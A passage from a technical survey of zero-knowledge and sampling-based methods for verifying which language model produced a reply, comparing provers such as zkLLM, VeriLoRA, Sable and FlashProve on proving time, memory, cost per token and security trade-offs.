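| zkLLM | One layer of LLaMA-2-7B, 2,048 tokens | Witness 44%, openings 26% |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | Openings 47%, lookups 27–39% |
| VeriLoRA | The same with 2,048 tokens | Lookups 27–39%, openings 26%, witness 16% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) on a GPU | Sumchecks and lookups 45–63%, commitments 18–25% |
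| Expander | One transformer block | Sumchecks 80–85%, commitments and openings 2–6% |
| ZKTorch | A multilayer perceptron | Commitments 56%, witness 14% |

The 47.8 seconds given earlier for zkLLM cover only one layer. All 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes, 2.5 times as long as Sun and colleagues reported. The newer code's proofs still pass if someone changes the weights, so a secure version would have to do more work.

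Expander gives a rare comparison of commitment schemes within one prover. With elliptic-curve commitments, the transformer block took 13.5 to 14.2 seconds to prove. With hash-based commitments, it took 9.3 seconds and verification took about 60% less time, but the proof was seven times larger. The hash version also used a smaller field. Commitments and openings took less than a second in every version, so most of the four to five seconds saved must come from faster arithmetic in the smaller field.

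### Text length and memory

Opening the commitment to the weights takes about the same time for a short text as for a long one. Sumcheck reduces the claim about a matrix product to a claim about one value of the weights' multilinear extension, no matter how many tokens the product covers. Adding tokens enlarges only the tables of intermediate values. In the VeriLoRA tests with 7 billion parameters, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, varying by less than 1%. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048.

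The whole proof took 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048, so the weights' share of proving time fell from 30% to under 5%. The time per token fell from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds. A bargaining agent that sends short offers would therefore need a lot of proving time per token, unless its prover can share the openings among several messages.

Some of the proofs Xia and colleagues attempted failed for lack of memory. DeepProve failed on a 40 GB card while committing to Gemma 3, because the model's vocabulary table is so large, but finished on an 80 GB card. Its version of a 7-billion-parameter model failed in every configuration they tried, sometimes because of a software defect. The memory needed on the host computer rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024. Gemma 3 itself takes about 0.5 GB at 16 bits per weight.

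Sable's layer-by-layer design raises this limit but does not remove it. Solberg's 96 GB card ran out of memory when he tried to prove eight texts of 4,096 tokens together, or one text of 32,768 tokens.

### Sable's profile

Attention also takes a growing share of Sable's time as the number of tokens increases. For each attention score, the prover commits to one softmax weight, makes one lookup and checks two constraint terms. With 4,096 tokens, the softmax sumchecks take 0.12 seconds per layer, about an eighth of the main proving pass. With 16,384 tokens, they take 1.25 seconds per layer, or 30% of the pass. Solberg puts attention's total share at about half of all the work at this length. The rest of that share presumably comes from attention's commitments, openings and matrix products.

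Sable spends little time generating the witness, the step that takes the most time in zkLLM at 2,048 tokens. The server and the prover run the same integer model, so the prover can generate the witness with ordinary integer operations instead of slow field arithmetic. Sable builds the witness three times for each of 64 layers. Each build takes about 42 milliseconds per layer for 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 8 of the 92.5 seconds. Xia and colleagues list number formats that suit both the server and the prover as an open problem for the medium term, but Sable already uses one, with the loss of accuracy described above.

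Solberg's largest speedup came from removing waits between the CPU and the GPU. When the CPU computed the Fiat–Shamir hashes, the GPU waited thousands of times per layer. Moving the hashes to the GPU and removing other delays cut the time to prove eight layers with 4,096 tokens from about 23 to 16 seconds. Replaying recorded GPU instructions then cut the time for the 64-layer proof from 133 to 106 seconds. With 16,384 tokens, the replay saved only 1%, because the GPU was already busy almost constantly.

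An earlier version of the prover built each layer's witness five times. Reducing this to three saved another 8 to 12.5%, with the largest gain on the longest text.

Better code would help the largest GKR rounds less, because they already use 83 to 88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth and could become at most about 20% faster without reading less data. Solberg expects a bigger reduction from models with sliding-window attention, in which most layers attend only to recent tokens, because the prover would have far fewer scores to process.

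### Proofs of fine-tuning and training

A training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. The backward pass computes gradients, which show how each number in the network affects the error, and the prover has to account for all of them. VeriLoRA proves low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow tables beside a large one. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, two tables of 4,096 × 8 have 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, but the gradients still have to pass through the whole model.

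Xia and colleagues give VeriLoRA's reported time as 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, after a one-time commitment of 156 to 554 seconds. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates a total of 2.9 TB of memory during a step, but its peak memory use in the new tests was 39.9 GB. At the measured 253 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps on texts of 2,048 tokens would take one GPU almost three days.

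VeriLoRA reports an overhead factor of about a thousand, but this figure is uncertain. Its timings for a 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds with the proof and 0.89 without, imply a factor of about 140. Xia and colleagues measured factors of 5,000 to 11,100 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The highest factor implies that a step on 2,048 tokens took 23 milliseconds without the proof. A full step needs about 5.7 × 10¹³ operations, which take an A100 at least 0.18 seconds, so the 23-millisecond baseline probably covered only part of the model. With a baseline of 0.18 seconds, the factor would be about 1,400 at most, which is closer to VeriLoRA's estimate.

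A proof of one step does not show which data the developer used in the rest of the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) aims to prove that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. The commitment also covers the data's sources and licenses. Xia and colleagues list 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for this system on two to four GPUs, but not the model's size, so it is unclear whether it is faster than VeriLoRA.

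Proofs of full training, in which every weight can change, have covered only much smaller networks. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. VeriDP proves that training limited the influence of each example and added the promised noise. It handles up to 11.2 million parameters and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one CPU core.

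Pre-training a frontier model takes far more computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimated overhead of 500,000 times for proofs of training. For a run that costs $100 million, that would mean $50 trillion. Even an overhead of 100 times, about what the best inference provers achieve, would mean $10 billion. The paper proposes that developers commit to intermediate values during training and later prove only randomly chosen steps. It estimates that this system, which does not exist yet, would add 2 to 10% to the developer's training cost, not counting the proofs themselves.

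### Auditing the finished model

An auditor who cares about what a model can do may not need to know how its developer trained it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot train the model on them in advance. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves its score. The work needed for the proof does not depend on the number of training steps. The auditor of a bargaining agent could use this method to test the model without receiving its weights.

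For 512 tokens on one A100, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They calculated these totals by adding up times for separate operations, according to how often each occurs in the model, and did not time a complete proof. They measured the matrix products directly at the sizes each model uses, with artificial numbers instead of real weights. For softmax, normalization and activation functions, they interpolated between measurements at other sizes, and they estimated the time to prepare the openings with a fitted formula.

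The sums are good evidence of which operations take the most time. Softmax takes 56 to 64% of the time in the four smaller models, while all the products with weight tables take only 4 to 6 seconds. The sums are less reliable as a forecast for a finished system, because a complete proof would also have to link more than a thousand separate arguments.

### Why a tenfold faster kernel may barely help

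Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a program. If that part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, then

> overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a new chip opens VeriLoRA's weight commitments ten times faster.

1. With 2,048 tokens, these openings take 11.5 of 253 seconds, so f is 0.045.
2. The chip reduces them to 1.15 seconds, and the whole proof now takes about 243 seconds.
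3. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.955 + 0.0045), or about 1.04. Even an infinitely fast chip would only raise it to 1.05.

With 64 tokens, the same chip would cut the proof from 38 to 27.7 seconds, a 1.37-fold speedup. For ZKTorch, where commitments take 56% of the time, computing them ten times faster would roughly halve the total. How much the chip helps therefore depends on the prover and the length of the text.

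Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a GPU program that made sumchecks eight times faster but complete proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, sumchecks must have taken between 24% and 45% of the original time. In a similar case from Sable's profile, Solberg made multiplication in the larger field 45% faster, but the GPU time for a layer fell by only 3%.

The formula also assumes that the other parts stay the same, which is often wrong. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that they expected to help. Keeping the program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and not writing intermediate values to disk saved 1.3. But a different method for MSMs added 1.3 seconds, because its fixed overhead outweighed its gains on short lists, and a new way of generating the witness added 2.2. With all four changes, proving one layer took 29.0 seconds instead of 29.1.

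### GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips

Most accelerators target work that matters less for the newest language-model provers. Of the 20 designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, nine mainly speed up MSMs or number-theoretic transforms. Sable and FlashProve do not use elliptic curves, so they have no MSMs to speed up. None of the 20 designs focuses on lookups, and only one accelerates witness generation. Only three were tested on machine-learning workloads, each a convolutional network for images.

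The reported speedups also depend on the baseline. PipeSC, a design for a custom sumcheck chip, is up to 2,756 times faster than a CPU program but only about five times faster than an earlier GPU prover. The GPU comparison is more relevant to an AI company that already owns GPUs.

The best design also depends on what slows a kernel down. On an A100, Xia and colleagues found that Reed–Solomon encoding used about 75% of the available memory bandwidth, so faster memory would help. Lookups used at most 5%, because threads spent much of their time waiting for each other while computing inverses. Sumchecks were limited by how fast the GPU could execute integer instructions. Sable avoids the inverses by adding fractions without dividing, and it runs on a newer card with 3.5 times as many cores, which helps explain why memory bandwidth limits its largest rounds instead.

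Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. They suit hashing and other work in which data streams through the chip in a fixed order. In one design, developers rearranged an encoder so that it no longer wrote to random places in memory. The design computed commitments up to 264 times faster than a CPU program, and a complete proof became 3.85 times faster.

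A custom chip can be faster still, but its designers have to commit to one kind of proof years in advance. A chip for 256-bit elliptic-curve arithmetic would have been a poor investment for Sable, whose field elements have 31 bits. Speed estimates for unbuilt chips also call for caution. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated its proving time from counts of operations and data transfers. His count of committed values was within 5% of the actual number, but the proofs took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as his central estimate for his GPU, partly because the estimate ignored waiting times.

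Tensor cores are a more promising option for AI companies, because their GPUs already have them. These units multiply matrices of small numbers, so a prover has to split each field element into pieces. In decimal digits, 47 · 36 becomes

> 4·3·100 + (4·6 + 7·3)·10 + 7·6 = 1,692

A tensor core can compute many such digit products at once, and other parts of the GPU then combine them and reduce the result modulo the prime. The TensorZKP system uses this approach for sumchecks and encoding, and its developers report a 36-fold speedup over ordinary GPU code. Another group used the matrix units of Google's TPU, an AI chip. Their number-theoretic transforms reached up to ten times the throughput of an older GPU system, but their MSMs only matched it. Both groups tested general-purpose proofs, so the gain for a complete language-model proof is still unknown.

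## Cheaper checks that give up part of the guarantee

A full proof covers every step of a reply, and even the fastest provers take 40 to 95 times as long as the model takes to run. Verification can take far less computation if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. Some methods check only a random part of the computation. Others rely on an outsider to repeat the computation, or on the maker of the chip. Several work only if the weights are public.

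### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, divided into blocks, and a share s of the blocks is wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − s, and k independent checks all miss them with probability

> (1 − s)^k

If half of the blocks are wrong, 10 checks miss them all about 0.1% of the time, and 20 checks about once in a million. If only 5% are wrong, 10 checks miss them all 60% of the time, and 20 checks 36%. Reducing that to one in a million takes 270 checks. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a provider who cheats throughout than one who changes a few blocks.

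The provider must not know in advance which blocks the verifier will check. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider can keep changing its commitment slightly until the selected blocks suit it. In FlashProve-Next, Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and wants a total risk below 2⁻⁴⁰. With some margin for other errors, (1 − s)^k must then be at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which takes 105 checks for s = 0.5 and 1,419 for s = 0.05. Fewer checks are enough if the verifier supplies the randomness after receiving the commitment.

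Some systems prove only a few of a model's blocks. Song, Lim and Yong's *Seal, then sample* (2026) proved 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds, without zero knowledge. It picked only three of those five at random. Three random checks miss a run with half its blocks wrong 12.5% of the time, and a run with 5% of its blocks wrong 86% of the time.

### One random path through the network

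In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues published a protocol that adds almost no work for the prover. It has four steps.

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, as for a full proof.
2. The server runs the model, commits to all the intermediate values and sends this commitment with the output.
3. The client sends a random number that selects a path. The path starts at one output value, moves to a random one of the values that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
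4. The server opens the values on the path, everything that feeds into them and the weights in between. The client recomputes each value on the path.

Checking isolated values would be less effective than checking a path, because two models often compute almost the same thing in their early layers. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts, and the average difference per block rose from about 0.013 at the start of the network to 0.267 at the end. A path always includes the late layers and is tied to the real input.

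On an RTX 3090, committing to the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. Verification took 12.44 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB. Committing was about 67,000 times faster than the paper's 388-second zkLLM run. The comparison somewhat favors the new protocol, because its tables of intermediate values have 64 rows, which suggests a text of 64 tokens, far shorter than zkLLM's code supports.

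The speed depends on assuming a weaker adversary. The formal analysis assumes that a cheating server runs some other model and commits to that model's intermediate values without altering them. Anchuri and colleagues also used gradient descent, the method that normally trains networks, to forge values that would fit the committed weights. They checked about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries, and every path showed a clear mismatch, but the tests cover only the attacks they tried. If a server can choose its values freely, checking one path cannot guarantee a detection probability above 1/N, where N is the width of the widest layer. For Llama-2-7B, that is at most 0.02%. Protecting language models against such a server remains an open problem.

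A low detection rate can still deter a company that serves many customers. If each check had only a 1% chance of catching a cheater, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Two agents that negotiate only once don't have these repeated checks.

The protocol also leaks some of the model's weights. By the paper's figures, each proof reveals roughly 790,000 of them, or 0.01% of the model, so an opponent who collected several thousand proofs could reconstruct much of it. The verifier needs only a commitment to the weights, not the weights themselves, but the protocol still suits models whose owners don't mind this leak.

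### FlashProve-Next: sampling the original computation

FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero knowledge. It also avoids the conversion to integers, because the server runs the ordinary floating-point model. Added code records the values that pass between operations, and the prover commits to these values after the reply is finished. The proof recomputes each sampled block from its recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within a rounding bound the provider committed to in advance. Every block starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors can't build up from one block to the next.

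The bounds have to be loose enough to accept honest computation and tight enough to expose a substitute. Song found no violation in 392,928 honest blocks from two small models. Replacing Qwen3-0.6B with another small model put 82% of the computation outside the bounds, and reducing the weights to 4 bits put 68% outside. However, with a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, some prefill operations exceeded the bounds by up to 39 times. A provider would have to turn that setting off, which together with using more precise output scores reduces its speed by 1 to 3%.

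Song samples the prompt, the reply and the choice of tokens separately. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation, so a single sample drawn from all three would seldom include it. Blocks that require more computation are also more likely to be sampled.

By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in one of these groups, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. Song chose this threshold to catch cost-cutting providers, since a cheaper model or coarser weights affect nearly every block. But a single word can decide a negotiation, and the default lets many words be changed without the guarantee applying. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work about 6.6-fold, and nearly a tenth of an offer could still be changed outside the guarantee.

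So far, sampling has not made these proofs fast to generate. For a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the prover took 450 seconds on one GPU, or 570 with preparation. This is about 103 times as long as generating the reply, so the overhead is no lower than for full proofs of much larger models. The run used 153 samples and an outside seed; the seed lowers the number of attempts a cheater can make. The proof was 8 MiB and took about 11 seconds to check. Song's largest complete test, on a model with 4 billion parameters, used only six samples.

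Song would prove at most 1% of replies to keep the total cost of proving below that of serving. The provider would commit to every reply before learning which ones to prove. That works for a large service but not for a bargaining agent, whose opponent needs assurance about one particular offer.

The verifier doesn't need the weights and has to trust only the auditor who vouches for the commitment. The 450-second version does not yet have a complete mathematical proof of secrecy. Song has one for an older design, which took 3,878 seconds on a smaller GPU for a 152-token text.

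### Fingerprints and repeated runs

A verifier who has the weights can run the model again. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) makes this practical by having the provider send a short fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer. The verifier processes the finished text in a single prefill and compares its own values with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. According to Song, a fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a reply of 1,024 tokens. Most of the verifier's work is the prefill, which took less than a second for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in Solberg's measurements.

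Fingerprints can be very sensitive. In results that Song cites for a similar method, DiFR, a model with 4-bit weights was ranked as more suspicious than the correct model in over 99.9% of comparisons. But TOPLOC's verifier needs access to the weights and the whole prompt, including any private instructions.

Verde, by Arun and colleagues (2025), leaves the repeated run to other servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If two servers disagree, a referee asks both for a value halfway through the run. If the values match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a run of a million steps. The servers agree on the values going into that step but not on the result, so the referee computes only that step to find the error. Anchuri and colleagues describe a similar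 protocol for two servers.

This requires honest servers to produce results that are identical to the last bit, because the referee would otherwise mistake rounding differences for cheating. Verde therefore uses operations that give the same result on different hardware. According to Song, they slow 32-bit inference on one GPU by 58 to 98%, not counting the second server's run. VeriLLM (2025) relies on verifiers who rerun the model and can lose a deposit they have staked. In both systems, the model's owner has to give the weights to the servers or verifiers that repeat the run.

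### Trusted hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing it. The chip uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it loaded. If the program includes a hash of the weights, the verifier can check which model produced a reply without seeing the weights.

This protection adds little overhead. In measurements by Cai and colleagues that Song cites, it reduced an H100's throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. That trust is harder to justify when the machine is in the opponent's building.

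### Delegated matrix products

In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the server computes the matrix products, and the client checks them and computes the non-linear functions. Checking a product with Freivalds' method saves no work for a single token, so Maverick moves most of the checking to a preparation phase.

Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input (5, 6). The correct output is (17, 39). A client who recomputed one random entry would overlook a single error half the time. During preparation, the client therefore adds the sum of the two rows, (4, 6), and the first row plus twice the second, (7, 10). The outputs have to follow the same pattern:

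> 4·5 + 6·6 = 17 + 39 = 56, and 7·5 + 10·6 = 17 + 2·39 = 95

If the server returns 40 instead of 39, the check fails on three of the four rows, and any other wrong output would also fail on at least three. In their benchmarks, Merbaum and colleagues use a code with eight times as many rows as the original matrix, in which any error affects at least half of the rows. The client combines 31 random rows and repeats the check once, which brings the risk of missing an error below 2⁻⁴⁰.

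For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, computing a product took 135 milliseconds on one processor core, while checking it took 3.95 milliseconds. Preparing the check took about two minutes, but the client can reuse the result for every later request. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, a laptop without a separate GPU received and verified 7 to 15 tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU did so at 24 to 33 tokens per second. At these speeds, a 100-token reply would take at most about 14 seconds. Accuracy barely drops because the client returns to floating-point numbers between products. Perplexity changed by at most 0.2%, compared with 1.9 to 8.3% for Sable's models.

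Merbaum and colleagues' scheme needs no trusted party, since anyone can recompute the encoded matrices. Storing those matrices is a bottleneck, however. The client needs the weights in this encoded form, so the weights have to be public. An optional mode hides the client's prompt from the server, but it doesn't hide the weights from the client, as the owner of a secret model would need.

### Verification through private inference

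*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses the secrecy of a prompt to check the server. Its faster version splits the prompt between two servers. To hide the number 7 modulo 101, for example, one server could receive 60 and the other 48. Each share looks random, but the servers can compute on both shares together.

The user adds three test tokens at random positions and arranges the attention so that they don't affect the real text. A trusted party has computed the correct scores for many such tokens in advance. The servers can't identify the test tokens, and with a prompt of 128 tokens there are about 366,000 possible sets of positions. The test can detect even one step of fine-tuning, which changed the scores by at least 471 in total, while honest runs differed by at most 10.9.

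Three test tokens can't show that the servers processed all the others, so a second protocol adds one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens and checks that a small predictor can recognize the pattern in the output. The predictor is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent across tokens, an honest run on 128 tokens would have at least one mismatch about 72% of the time, so a practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches.

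Pal and colleagues measured 22.1 seconds for one token from Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. Their method is no longer faster than full proofs. At their measured rate, 100 tokens take 38 minutes, while Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a model more than four times as large in a minute and a half. The method makes sense mainly for users who want to hide their prompts anyway. The weights are public, and users have to trust that the two servers do not collude.

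### Two owners with secret weights

The table compares what each method requires when the model's owner and the verifier are opponents. Every method also requires someone to confirm that the reference weights, or the commitment to them, belong to the right model.

| Method | Whom the verifier trusts | Does the verifier need the weights? | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random path | The server not to forge intermediate values | No, a commitment is enough | No, each proof reveals some |
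| FlashProve-Next | Nobody else | No, a commitment is enough | Yes |
| TOPLOC | Nobody else | Yes | No |
| Verde | At least one honest server | No, but the other servers do | No, other servers hold them |
| VeriLLM | Verifiers with a deposit at stake | No, if others verify | No, the verifiers hold them |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | No | Yes |
| Maverick | Nobody else | Yes, in encoded form | No |
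| Private inference | Servers that do not collude, and whoever prepares the test | No, only the test scores | No |

Only trusted hardware and FlashProve-Next could work for two owners who distrust each other and both keep their weights secret. Trusted hardware is the practical choice today because it covers the whole run and slows the model by at most about 15% in the tests above. Both owners would have to trust the same manufacturer, but they could reduce the risk of tampering by renting machines in a neutral data center. FlashProve-Next removes the need to trust a manufacturer, but its default threshold is too loose for a short offer, and it has been tested only on small models.

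The owners could also let the auditor who examined both models rerun each reply and compare fingerprints. This would take seconds and keep the weights secret from the opponent, but the auditor would have to hold both models and read both sides' private instructions.

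## How fast the cost has fallen and how far frontier models are

zkLLM needed 30.2 picoseconds of proving time per parameter per token in April 2024, and FlashProve needed 0.56 in November 2026. That is a 54-fold drop in 31 months, or about 4.7-fold a year, with proving time halving about every five months. But the two measurements differ in much more than their dates, and correcting for the differences mostly gives a slower decline, about 1.8-fold a year with the least favorable corrections.

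The table uses nominal sizes for dense models and active parameters for mixtures of experts. Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable. They list DeepProve, zkAgent and Attestable's prover as zero-knowledge systems.

| Date | System and model | Hardware | Tokens | Seconds | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ZKML, distilled GPT-2 | CPU server | 1 (inferred) | 3,652 | 45,000,000 | Yes |
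| April 2024 | zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 | 30.2 | Yes |
| 2025 | zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | 32 (inferred) | 21.8 | 5,500 | With an addition |
| 2026 | DeepProve, GPT-2 | CPU server | Whole sequence | 0.34 per token | 2,800 | Yes |
| 2026 | zkAgent, GPT-2 | CPU server | 512 | 154 | 2,400 | Yes |
| August 2026 | Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | Up to 16,000 | 0.019 per token | 0.61 | Yes |
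| November 2026 | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 | 0.56 | Yes |
| November 2026 | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 1 × 1,024 | 59 | 3.6 | Yes |
| November 2026 | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 1 × 4,096 | 92.5 | 0.71 | No |
| November 2026 | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253 | 0.48 | No |
| November 2026 | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 1 × 16,384 | 398 | 0.76 | No |
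| November 2026 | Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 1 × 4,096 | 84.7 | 6.3 | No |

The GPT-2 rows say little about the trend, because they come from CPUs and because small models cost more per parameter.

### What went into the 54-fold drop

Batching accounts for a large part of the drop in cost. FlashProve reaches 0.56 picoseconds by proving 24 requests together, while zkLLM proved a single text. With one request, FlashProve is only 8.5 times faster than zkLLM. With two requests of 1,024 tokens each, which together match the length of zkLLM's text, FlashProve would take about 66 seconds (roughly 52 per batch plus 7 per request), or 2.0 picoseconds, a 15-fold drop from zkLLM. zkLLM might also have gained from batching, but probably less, because openings, the main work that several texts can share, took only about a quarter of its time.

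The GPUs are also newer. Solberg notes that his RTX PRO 6000 has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100, and in his cost model he treats an H100 as about equally fast for proofs. If the newer cards are 3.5 times faster at this work, better software accounts for a 15-fold drop, not a 54-fold one. Applying both corrections leaves a factor of about four, which gives the 1.8-fold yearly rate. But zkLLM ran faster on a cheaper consumer card, which suggests that core counts don't predict speed well.

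FlashProve also benefits from a shorter text, since a token in a 1,024-token text attends, on average, to half as many others as one in a 2,048-token text. The effect of the mixture of experts depends on which parameters are counted. Dividing by all 400.7 billion would give 0.023 picoseconds and a 1,300-fold drop, but most of those parameters aren't used to compute any given token. Dividing by only the active parameters can make a prover look slow, because it still has to open the commitment to the unused experts. By that measure, Sable's result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is less than five times better than zkLLM's, although the same prover is over 40 times better on a dense model.

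Sable's proof of one 4,096-token text is probably the best evidence for the trend, because it uses a dense model, no batching and a longer text than zkLLM's. It shows a 42-fold drop. After the correction for GPUs, the drop is about 12-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and its integer model loses more accuracy than zkLLM's did. Sable also proves some things that zkLLM did not, including the choice of every token.

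Attestable's figure would be stronger evidence if others could reproduce it. Xia and colleagues list it as the speed for one text at a time, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Per active parameter, that speed is almost six times FlashProve's speed with a single request.

A fair comparison would have the old and new provers prove the same statement on the same GPU, with the same dense model and texts, at the same security level and accuracy. LLaMA-2-13B is available for this test, but someone would first have to fix the security flaw in zkLLM's public code.

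Comparing proofs of the same model can still overstate progress. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At full batch, FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster. But the earlier proof took around 3,200 picoseconds per active parameter and token, a hundred times as long as zkLLM took in 2024, so most of the 5,700-fold gain reflects how slow that proof was.

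### The trend in overhead, and the dispute over baselines

Comparing overheads partly corrects for faster hardware. zkLLM's overhead was roughly 1,600 to 2,400, estimated from the A100's peak speed, and FlashProve's is 72 to 94. Overhead therefore fell 17- to 33-fold, or three- to fourfold a year.

The correction works only if a new GPU speeds up the model and the proof equally. Chip makers have mostly improved multiplication of low-precision numbers, which helps the model more than the proof. FlashProve's baseline uses 8-bit floating point, while the estimate for zkLLM assumes 16 bits. With a 16-bit baseline, FlashProve's overhead would be lower and the improvement would look larger.

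Developers disagree about the right baseline for measuring overhead. Anthropic used vLLM, while Solberg mainly compares against his own integer server. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, his 84.7-second proof takes only 17 times as long as running the model on that server, because the server is slow at decoding this model and takes about three seconds to write the 16-token reply. The proof takes 41 times as long as prefill alone.

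The server's load can matter even more. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results in which an Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 system generated 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, but 804 with five. A prover's overhead relative to decoding would differ by a factor of 61 between these two baselines.

Suppose a bargaining agent running on Qwen2.5-32B reads 4,096 tokens and writes 512. At the measured time per token, Sable would take about 104 seconds to prove this. The overhead depends on how the agent's owner serves the model:

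| Baseline on the same GPU | Running time per reply | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg's server, one conversation | 19.8 s | 5 |
| Solberg's server, 32 conversations | 2.4 s | 43 |
| SGLang with FP8, 32 conversations | 1.4 s | 74 |

All three are correct, but they suit different purposes. A provider deciding how many GPUs to buy should use the last one, because without proofs it would serve the fastest acceptable version of the model on busy machines. By that standard, Anthropic's 72 to 94 is a sensible range, and Solberg's figure of about 90 against FP8 is more useful than his 41 to 50. An owner with a GPU reserved for one agent can reasonably use the first, since the relevant comparison is with the 20 seconds the reply takes anyway.

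### What a proof costs in dollars

Solberg prices his GPU at $2.50 an hour, the public rate of the cloud company CoreWeave. At that price, a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. The table uses the same hourly price for FlashProve's H100. Each extra dollar per hour for the H100 would add about $2.50 per million tokens in a full batch.

| Proof | Cost per text | Cost per million tokens |
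|---|---|---|
| Sable, one text of 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents | $16 |
| Sable, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 4.4 cents | $11 |
| Sable, one text of 16,384 tokens | 28 cents | $17 |
| FlashProve, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 0.65 cents | $6.30 |
| FlashProve, one text of 1,024 tokens | 4.1 cents | $40 |

With an overhead of 72, running Llama 4 Maverick on the same texts costs about 9 cents per million tokens. Whether customers would pay for proofs depends on what they pay now. For a model priced at $1 per million tokens, adding a FlashProve proof at cost would multiply the bill by more than seven. At $10 per million, it would add 63%. Proofs are easiest to afford for expensive models, but those tend to be larger, which makes them more expensive to prove.

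These prices cover every token that passes through the model. FlashProve's default proof checks the choice of only one token, so checking the choice of a million tokens would cost about $6,500. The prices also exclude data transfer. At 18.78 MB per request, FlashProve's proofs for a million tokens take up 18 GB. Sable's would take up 35 GB if each proof covered a single 4,096-token text.

### How far frontier models are

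Most frontier developers do not publish the sizes of their models. Cai, Frye and colleagues (2026) write in *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* that models able to automate software development have trillions of parameters. Total size mainly affects storage and the one-time commitment. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, 4-bit weights would take 1 TB, and FlashProve's commitment would take a little over three hours instead of 39 minutes if the time grew in proportion. Proving time depends more on the number of active parameters. With 100 billion active parameters, FlashProve would currently prove 18 tokens per second, and a million tokens would cost $39. Size alone is therefore manageable, at least for a mixture of experts.

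Text length is a much bigger gap. FlashProve accepts 1,024 tokens, and Solberg has proved up to 16,384. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents with long texts and many rounds of interaction now account for most production traffic, and its benchmark for such agents uses a context of a million tokens.

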